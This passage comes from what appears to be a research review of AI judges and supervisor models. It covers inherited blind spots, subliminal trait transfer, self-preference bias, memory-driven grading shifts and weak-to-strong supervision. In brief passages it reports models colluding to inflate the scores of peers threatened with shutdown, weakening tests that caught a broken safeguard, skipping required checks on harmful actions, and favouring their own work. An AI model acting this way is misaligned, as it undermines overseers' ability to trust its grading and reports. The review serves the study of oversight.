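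The students still knew most of the answers they refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", students of the strict judges gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former states they had refused to answer about. This suggests that a developer could recover much of what such a model seems to have lost, but until then users would not get those answers.

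Across all the new questions, students of strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred. Students that abstained equally often, but whose graders rejected correct answers at random, refused 26.6. The strict judges had changed which questions their students refused without making them refuse more overall. A developer who checked only accuracy and the abstention rate would probably have missed the problem.

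Using several judges didn't help either, because they shared the blind spot. A majority vote of five judges, at the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the students trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. A looser vote rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train a student with it.

The damage went beyond questions about former states. On new questions that asked which country a place is in, students of strict judges refused 83% of those that Llama had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% for students of equally strict random graders and 3% for students of the answer key. An answer key also did damage on one dataset, where it recognised only certain wordings and rejected over a third of the correct answers. These rejections were spread across all kinds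 of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. When the researchers forced them to answer, those models were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training, so they had lost knowledge as well as learned to refuse.

### Letting the student grade itself

If little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, the student might do as well without that knowledge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

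On new questions, students trained on their own majority vote scored on average 0.2 points lower than students trained on the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher. The majority-vote students refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states. The vote reflects only the student's own uncertainty about former states, so it has much less of a blind spot to pass on.

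Self-grading fails when the student is confidently wrong. On one set of questions, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when 29 of its 32 samples agreed. A threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the score fell 3.4 points below the score from training with the answer key. Setting the threshold properly requires some questions with known answers. Better graders also raised scores. Students graded by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than self-graded ones, and those graded by the judge that saw the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher.

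These results all concern short factual questions. Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect in decisions about whether to refuse harmful requests, but couldn't test for it because the judges' errors didn't cluster by category. They built the list of capitals after noticing the judges' rejections in the training data, but before running any model on the list. At the more lenient setting, Llama lost between 3% and 42% of the former-state capitals depending on the judge, and results also varied widely between runs with the same judge. Some judges may therefore not make a model lose a whole category of answers. Before training, a developer can count how many reliable answers the judge rejects for each kind of question, which takes little work and would have exposed this problem.

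### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher model's text can pass on a preference that the text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in that study chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. Harmful tendencies also passed through number lists.

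This seems less strange once we remember that one set of weights produces both the numbers and the opinions about owls. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a geometric explanation. Let Δ be the change in weights that separates the teacher from the starting model, and δ a student's step away from the same starting model. The squared distance between student and teacher changes by

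|δ|² − 2 δ·Δ

so a small step brings the student closer whenever it points even partly in the teacher's direction. Suppose the teacher's preference moved two weights by 3 and 4 units, and training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's first weight by 1. The squared distance falls from 25 to 20. The student has learned only about numbers, but its weights are now nearer to those of a model that loves owls. The preference will tend to follow, though not in every case.

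Hatami and colleagues found the effect in models that process images. The teachers counted shapes in a picture and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on these numbers chose the teacher's favourite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students did.

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. When the teacher loved dolphins, copies of GPT-4.1 nano trained on its paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than copies trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the preference. The increase was 11.1 points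 for eagles and about two or three points for elephants and wolves. The effect for owls was not significant.

Students picked up the teacher's preference even when the sentences they trained on contradicted it. Those trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, and the increase for eagles was 12.8 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same hostile sentences had no significant effect, so merely mentioning dolphins doesn't explain the increase. According to another check, the teacher had softened the criticism in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases. The researchers read paraphrases that this check had flagged, but no one validated the full set by hand. They ran the experiment only with the two animals that had shown the strongest effects.

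In coaching, where a supervisor model rewrites a successor's answers and developers train the successor on the rewrites, the successor might pick up traits that no reader would find in the text. Checking every rewrite for accuracy would not rule this out.

A teacher also passes on its style, which is easier to see. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, looked at sequences of word types, such as an adjective followed by a noun, in the output of 12 public models. Each model descended from one trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and had since been trained further, including with reinforcement learning. The method picked out R1 from a pool of candidate teachers for all 12. Two of them had trained on R1's text again, which would have refreshed the pattern, but the other ten had not. Later training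 by someone else therefore doesn't reliably remove a teacher's style.

### When only the scores carry the trait

A grader passes on much less information than a teacher. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference just by choosing between two answers. A neutral student wrote number lists, and a judge that had been told to love an animal picked the best and worst of them. Training on these choices raised the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. In some cases the effect grew in a second round, but it was weak for pandas. The researchers also selected lists by how much more likely they became once the judge was told to love the animal, which is not how ordinary judges choose answers.

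In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score instead. Their design resembles the matching test proposed earlier for parallel process. They trained pairs of identical students, giving one a judge that preferred, for example, elephants and the other a judge that preferred tigers. The students wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, and each judge scored a list by how likely the judge itself was to write it. If the students' preferences then differed in the same direction as their judges', shared origins could not explain the difference.

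The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of list. They discarded two because the student too rarely wrote valid lists, and found transfer in 17 of the other 46. For two combinations, they also trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that the difference between the judges had caused it.

However, the effects were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animals that students named when asked changed in only two combinations, which could be chance given how many the researchers tested. When the judges' trait was instead a love of being rude or harsh, some Qwen students described themselves that way more often, by up to one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk. It may become one over longer training, but the effect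 was small, the models had under two billion weights, and the judges were not grading quality.

These results fit the guess in the first section that learning from a model's text would pass on more incidental habits than learning from its scores, but the experiments used such different models and measures that the size of the gap means little. Scores can still do a lot of harm, as with the lost capitals, where the judge's verdicts followed something visible in the question that the student could easily turn into a rule.

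Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model from the student's own family. These judges' scores reflected their favourite animals, but the lists they favoured were different from the ones that would have changed the student's preferences. Hidden preferences may therefore be a smaller problem with an unrelated grader. This doesn't extend to blind spots about kinds of question, which Llama picked up from judges made by other companies.

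### Ten generations of students

AI companies train one successor after another, so a trait that passes to one model might keep passing to later ones. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with chains of ten students in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They trained a copy of Qwen to prefer owls and had it write number lists. A fresh copy of the original Qwen trained on those lists and wrote lists for the next copy, and so on. Only the first model in each chain trained on text about owls.

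The researchers then asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

Most of the loss came at the first step. After that, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average, since

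0.556 × 0.898⁹ ≈ 0.211

At that pace the rate would fall to about 7% by generation 20. But the losses were getting smaller, so the trait might last longer, and we can't tell from ten generations whether it would ever disappear.

Vo and colleagues also recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, and calculated the average difference between the owl-loving teachers and the original Qwen. They then measured how far each student had moved in the direction of that difference. To avoid circularity, they scored each chain with a direction from the other two chains' teachers. By generation ten, the students still had about 57% of their teachers' movement in one of the later layers, although they mentioned owls only about a fifth as often.

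When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations still leaned in the teachers' direction on every question. To check that this lean was meaningful, the researchers took the difference in activations between each of these students and the original Qwen and added it to the original Qwen's activations. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt. The same procedure with a student from a chain that had never had the preference produced no mentions of owls.

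An audit that runs in only one setting could therefore pass a model that still has the trait, much as Guest's measurements at the end of the training year may have missed an influence that appeared later. Looking at activations is only a partial solution, because this method needed the original teachers and the researchers already knew what to look for. Repeating the audit with the system prompt from training would have revealed the owl trait much more easily.

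The decay rates describe only these three chains. The researchers chose two of them because their first teachers produced plenty of usable number lists. Eight teachers trained identically except for the random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so very little training data survived the filter, and the preference was not passed on. Each student started from the original Qwen, whereas a company might build on the previous model's weights, which could preserve the trait better or even strengthen it. The experiment also tested only one harmless preference in one model, and its restricted form of training may itself be responsible for the effect.

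### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

That restricted form is low-rank training, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where A and B are two narrow matrices, r is their rank and α sets the size of the change. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 addition to it has only 64,000. Low-rank training is cheap, and Yue and Vance used it too.

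Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning is a side effect of this method, which is usually called LoRA. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middling ranks and weak at very low or very high ones. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks, the easiest way for a small addition to imitate the teacher's numbers is to take on the teacher's preference.

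They also found that the system prompt had a large effect. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt. Under Qwen's own prompt, the figure was 0.9%, compared with 8.9% before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with Nief and colleagues about low-rank training. They trained all the weights of Pythia, a small research model, using plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method of updating weights. The preference still passed on, so low-rank training is not strictly necessary. But Pythia has only 160 million weights, and Nief and colleagues used models with 4 to 7 billion, so the earlier result may still hold for larger models. Neither team can say much about the original experiments on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning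 service works.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Preferences passed between models with different architectures in 14% of runs. The researchers tried many training settings to find out whether transfer was possible at all, so these percentages don't show how often it would happen in practice. The results do suggest that transfer is much stronger between models with shared origins, which is a concern for companies that train a successor on an earlier model's text.

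Penalising movement away from the starting model, as in the formula at the start of this section, may reduce the effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty that is strong early in training and then fades substantially reduced the unwanted traits and kept much of the intended improvement. It also reports that the student's preferences sometimes rose and then fell during training, and could shift even when the teacher had no preference to pass on. A developer who tests for inherited traits should therefore measure them several times during training and compare the student with one trained by a neutral teacher.

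## Experiments on judges: favouring relatives, sharing errors and carrying habits over

If students pick up a grader's habits and blind spots, developers need to know which ones the grader has. Favouritism is an obvious worry because a supervisor model is often a close relative of its successor. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others. Family bias is the same tendency towards the output of related models, as when one version of Qwen favours another.

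### Is the relative's answer simply better?

The simplest measure of a judge's bias is how much more often it picks answers from its own model family than from other families. This measure doesn't distinguish favouritism from good judgment, because a judge from the best family should pick that family's answers most often.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, got around this by having every judge assess every family. Models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers, once in each order, which gave

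194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

No judge assessed an answer it had written itself. An answer that won in both orders scored 1, and one that won in only one order scored 0.5. The researchers then looked at how different judges treated the same family:

| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
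| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

The Qwen and Yi judges both raised their own family's scores by 7.6 points, but the simple measure would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. Qwen gave its own family 0.620 and the others an average of 0.460, while Yi gave its own family 0.497 and the others 0.501. Yi's bias doesn't show in this comparison because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, and the other judges scored them well below 0.497.

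In symbols, judge j's average score for family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + q(c) + f(j, c)

where q is the panel's general opinion of the family and f is whatever judge j adds or subtracts. With four families, comparing a judge's score for its own family with its scores for the others gives (4/3)(q + f). Comparing different judges' scores for one family gives (4/3)f, which leaves quality out.

As a further check, two annotators labelled 400 of the comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers. Adjusting for their verdicts barely changed the estimated bias. But the annotators agreed with each other on only about two thirds of the comparisons, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

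The judges also changed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, a problem unrelated to family. An unsure judge that picks its favourite with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The Gemma judge contradicted itself in 78.8% of comparisons, so it must often have been following the order of the answers. A reversed verdict counts equally for both answers, which hides any favouritism in it. Among consistent verdicts the bias was 21 points, but that figure leaves out most of Gemma's verdicts and doesn't describe the panel as a whole.

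### Eight models rank each other's medical answers

The models in that study date from 2024. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight much newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

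bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the others put an answer fifth on average and its writer puts it third, the bias is two places. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Five of them show why the choice of measure matters:

| Judge | Rivals it ranked below its own answer | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
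|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Most of the wins that make Opus 5 look the most biased in the first column were probably deserved, because the other judges also tended to rank its answers first. Qwen 3.5 rarely put itself ahead of its rivals but still ranked its answers higher than any other judge did. Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them more than two places higher, presumably because it scores all answers harshly. A developer who looked only at Terra's scores would have concluded that it undervalued its own answers.

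The 1.22 figure is slightly larger than the number of places each judge moves its own answer. Moving one answer up by k places pushes the other seven down by k/7 on average, and the measure adds the two shifts to give 8k/7. Setting 8k/7 equal to 1.22 gives a k of about 1.07.

Keeping the answer fixed removes differences in quality between answers, but the model that wrote the answer may still be its best judge. If a model knows about a drug interaction that the other seven don't, it will mention the interaction and then rightly rank its answer higher for including it. A model that mistakenly believes in an interaction will also rank its answer higher for mentioning it. Doctors would have to determine which happens more often, and their review of these answers is incomplete.

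The bias isn't explained by judges favouring a name they recognise. When the researchers named the writer of each answer on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The bias didn't depend on the scoring criteria either. It was 1.26 places when judges ranked answers to 100 questions without any criteria.

Familiar wording is a more plausible explanation for the family bias. Awuni and colleagues recorded how predictable each judge found each answer. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability to a word or word fragment in a related model's answer as to one in an unrelated model's. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family bias by 61%. This is only a correlation, and judges could find an answer predictable because they agree with its content.

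### Where the bias disappears or reverses

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign that judges favoured their own family in any of the three model families tested. The researchers compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers, and the remaining differences were all under 0.04 standard deviations. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found that judges were less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family. The effect was modest and didn't substantially change how the models compared.

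*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which write one word after another, with diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once. Two of the six judges gave lower scores to answers from other models of their own type. The analysis estimated each judge's treatment of its own answers separately, so self-preference could not distort this result.

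Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found the widest spread in self-preference. They tested 20 models on pairs of about equally good answers, meaning that two outside models' average scores for them differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline of how often it picked a pre-chosen answer in both orders when neither was its own.

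LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese model, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 23 points the other way. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no bias.

The baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does. When neither answer is the judge's own, each is equally likely to be the pre-chosen one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. A model that writes long answers but prefers short ones would therefore appear biased against its own answers, and this might fully explain Sonnet 4.5's result.

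A bias score near zero doesn't always mean the judge is fair. The smallest Llama model in the study picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline. It had no measurable bias because it almost never gave the same verdict when the order was switched.

These studies used different tasks, models and ways of controlling for quality, so we can't tell which difference explains their disagreement. Favouritism is common but not universal, and even within one study it varies a lot between judges. A company would have to measure it for its own supervisor model, on the kind of work that model will grade.

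### Preferring one's own work to better human work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a clean, simple one.

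None of the six models tested in a second round in November 2026 met the employee standard. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models also preferred their own output to better human work. Quality can't explain that preference if the human work was better.

A general preference for AI-written work might instead explain this. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which medical judges favoured AI-written answers over human ones, apparently because of their length and language. Some long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A developer could separate the two explanations by having each model compare the human work with another company's output as well as its own.

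The consequences of a low score may also affect how a model judges. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes inflated the score of another model threatened with shutdown, and a later replication found the same tendency.

### Why agreement between judges can mislead

A developer who distrusts one judge might add a second and accept only what both approve. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each judge misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

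p² + r · p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each one misses. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, so 13.6% of faults get past both judges, more than three times as many. Once the first judge has missed a fault, the second misses it 68% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of all answers are faulty and that both judges approve every sound answer. Then 2.2% of the answers that one judge approves are faulty. Requiring approval from a second judge cuts this to 0.4% if that judge is independent, but only to 1.5% with the correlated judge.

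The correlated judges also agree with each other more often, giving the same verdict on 98.7% of all answers, compared with 96.8% for the independent pair. A developer who chose the pair with the higher agreement would therefore let more faults through.

Judges can even agree without reading the answers. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges chose whichever answer came first about 78% of the time. Two judges that ignored the content and did this independently would still agree on

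0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds of comparisons.

Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If every pair of judges has a correlation of r, averaging the scores of n judges reduces random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By this formula, a correlation of about 0.44 would be enough to reduce nine judges to two. It is therefore less surprising that the five-judge vote in the previous section shared a blind spot about the capitals of former states.

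Two human judges can share an error in the same way. In the drug treatment programmes described earlier, a clinic that checked therapists' generous self-ratings against their supervisors' ratings would have been falsely reassured.

The most worrying overlap for a supervisor model is between the faults it misses and the mistakes its successor makes. A judge might miss 20% of faults in general but far more of those made by a closely related model, because the two may have learned the same false information. Testing the judge on an unrelated model's mistakes wouldn't reveal this. To measure it, the developer needs a set of the successor's own answers, checked by people or a reliable program, and a count of how many faults get past each judge and how many get past all of them. A later section covers tools for choosing more independent judges.

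### Notes that change later grading

Some models now keep notes between sessions, which can also cause errors when they act as judges. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how notes from harmless conversations affect later work, including the grading of mathematical proofs.

In the grading experiments, five Claude models first read a message from a user. In the ten "empathy" messages, the user described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness rather than advice. In the ten "rigour" messages, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and was frustrated at being reassured instead of corrected. The models could then write a note for future use, which the researchers loaded into a fresh session.

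In the new session, the researchers gave the model proposed solutions to olympiad problems, presenting each solution as the user's own. The model graded each one as incorrect (0), partial (1), almost correct (2) or correct (3). The researchers used 1,000 solutions with known grades and compared each model's grading with and without the notes.

Rigour notes made all five models grade strong proofs more harshly. The largest drop was 0.206 grades, for Claude Opus 4.8, which is about the same as marking one strong proof in five a full grade lower. Empathy notes had less effect. Only two models graded flawed proofs higher, Opus 4.7 by 0.184 grades and Opus 4.8 by 0.111.

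The notes had much larger effects on some other tasks. Without notes, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With rigour notes, Sonnet 5 did so for 64.5% of them, Opus 4.7 for 60.5% and Fable 5 for 53.9%. With empathy notes, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%.

A supervisor model that keeps notes could make the same mistake. If it wrote "check this model's work harshly" after a careless batch of answers, it might later mark down sound answers.

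### Is this parallel process?

This somewhat resembles what happens in psychotherapy supervision. Behaviour that suited one conversation reappears unintentionally in another, where it does harm. The comparison is with the same individual's usual behaviour, as in Tracey and colleagues' study of supervision.

But in upward parallel process, the trainee starts to behave like the client. These models kept following the user's request and didn't behave like the distressed user. The second session also seems to continue the relationship with the same user, whereas parallel process needs two relationships. A closer human comparison is a tutor who hears "please be gentle with me today" and still overlooks the student's mistakes a month later.

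Liang and colleagues call this overgeneralization. They say it can happen when the model writes a note that is broader than the original request, or when it applies a memory to a situation the memory doesn't cover. Overly broad notes appear to have been common, since about 92% of the rigour notes and 48% of the empathy notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work.

Another of their experiments compared notes with full transcripts of the same sessions. The models first spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests. They then faced tests that were correct and had caught a broken safeguard, such as a faulty permission check. In 82% of cases, Sonnet 5 with its own notes altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in under 1% of cases with the transcripts and in 3% with no memory. This suggests that exposure to the earlier sessions was not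 enough to carry the behaviour over, since the transcripts did not have the same effect as the notes.

A model can also extend a permission to new tasks without a written rule telling it to. In a third experiment, users told the models to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. Sonnet 4.6 later had to carry out batches of decisions that someone had already reviewed, and each batch contained one harmful item. It acted without the necessary check about 83% of the time, whether it had notes or only a transcript.

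On this evidence, ordinary overgeneralization is the better explanation, because in every case the earlier user had asked for the behaviour or the earlier task had required it. Developers could test for something closer to parallel process by having a grader read a transcript in which a user is curt and dismissive but makes no request about feedback, then grade somebody else's work. Another copy would grade the same work after reading a polite version of the transcript. If the first copy gave lower grades, the user's manner alone would have carried over.

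## Experiments in which a less capable model labels, critiques or coaches a stronger one

The judges in the previous section were mostly about as capable as the models they graded, but a supervisor model is often less capable than its successor. AI researchers have studied this situation by having a weak model supervise a strong one on tasks with known answers. The strong model usually ends up better than its supervisor, but it also learns some of the supervisor's mistakes.

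### How much of the gap a student recovers

Weak-to-strong generalization means that a stronger model performs better than the weaker model whose labels trained it. Researchers usually measure it by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score the same strong model gets after training on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80. The student gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so it recovered 0.6 of the gap. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would recover none of the gap.

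Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger student models on those labels. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

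Results were much worse for reward modelling, where a model predicts which chatbot answer people will prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is a concern for AI oversight because reward modelling is the closest of the tested tasks to grading a successor's conversations.

On chess puzzles, student models recovered less of the performance gap when they were much larger than their supervisor. Using a series of models, each labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results. This helped only a little with language questions and not at all with reward modelling.

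### Which errors the student picks up

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the student models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors.

The share of the gap recovered doesn't show how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats. Suppose the supervisor's score of 60 and the student's score of 72 come from 100 yes-or-no questions. If they agree on 80 questions, the student has repeated 24 of the supervisor's 40 errors, corrected 16 and made 4 new ones. If they agree on 64, it has repeated 16, corrected 24 and made 12 new ones. The student recovers 0.6 of the gap in both cases, so a developer looking for inherited blind spots would have to count repeated and new errors separately.

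Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. But Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human supervisors more easily than these students imitated small models, because human behaviour is so common in training text. A successor might also imitate an earlier model more easily if its training text includes a lot of that model's output.

Later theory gives several explanations for why a strong model corrects some of its weak supervisor's errors and absorbs others. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from earlier training, and that the weak labels draw it out. The labels then only need to be good enough to show which task the strong model should do. On this account, a weak supervisor can't do much for a strong model that lacks the knowledge.

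*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can beat its teacher even when it has no extra knowledge and is no larger. In the simplest case, both are linear regressions, and the student does better only when it has enough labels to learn from but not so many that it copies the teacher's random errors. The paper cites a 2025 study that found a similar pattern in language models, where adding more of the teacher's labels eventually erased the student's advantage.

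Systematic errors are harder to remove. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove for one class of models that a student trained to match a biased teacher keeps a substantial error no matter how much data it has. They propose having the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of giving it answers.

For example, suppose a teacher always estimates half the true amount. If the truth is 10, a student that copies the teacher will answer 5. If the student starts at 0 and the teacher estimates its error, the teacher will say 5 and the student will move to 5. The remaining error is 5, which the teacher estimates as 2.5, so the student moves to 7.5. After k rounds, the student's error is

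10 × (1/2)^k

which approaches zero. The method needs some correct answers, because the teacher has to learn what the student's errors look like. It also wouldn't fix a complete blind spot, since a teacher that always estimates the error as zero never moves the student.

Another approach is to pass on only what the weak model learned from its own training. *Allspark* (2026) describes a method that compares the weak model before and after reinforcement learning and uses the difference as a reward for the strong one. The formula given earlier for the ideal result of reinforcement learning explains why this could work. Rearranging it gives

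r(y) = b · log(p/p₀) + a constant

so the change in the weak model's probabilities reveals the reward that trained it. The strong model can then learn from that reward without copying the weak model's answers, though any mistakes in the reward would still carry over.

### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

A developer with several possible supervisors would naturally pick the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can be the wrong choice, because a student can reproduce some kinds of error and not others. For the simplest kind of student they consider,

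student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce

where all errors are average squared errors and A is what the student would get wrong even with correct labels.

In one of their examples, the supervisors' error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We get these numbers if A is 2 and the supervisor's error has two parts, of size 4 and 1. The student does better than its supervisor, with an error of 3, if it can reproduce only the small part, and worse, with an error of 6, if it can reproduce only the large part. By the same formula, the student would also have an error of 6 under a more accurate supervisor with an error of 4, if it could reproduce all of that error.

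A student learns a grader's errors more easily when they follow a simple rule, such as always marking down answers to a certain kind of question, than when they are scattered. This fits the earlier experiment in which Llama stopped answering questions about the capitals of former states.

Developers can't tell from the supervisors' labels alone which supervisor is better. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the questions, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical, and only the true answers differ. In one, a developer should give the first supervisor five eighths of the weight, and in the other only three eighths. To choose correctly, the developer needs some questions with known answers. The number needed may be manageable, because it depends on how many supervisors the developer is comparing and how noisy the answers are, not on the size of the student.

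In a simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. But all the experiments used synthetic data, and the theory covers only students whose answers are a linear function of the labels. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a misleading guide for developers in practice.

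### Filtering out doubtful labels

Instead of choosing between supervisors, a developer could keep one supervisor and discard its least reliable labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They then trained stronger students on only the labels this filter trusted most. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest Qwen student on each task, with the smallest Qwen teacher they tried:

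| | Multiple choice | Competition maths | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 52.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Student before training | 79.4 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| Trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0 | 26.0 | 38.1 |
| Trained on filtered labels | 87.1 | 26.6 | 44.1 |
| Trained on correct labels | 87.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 |

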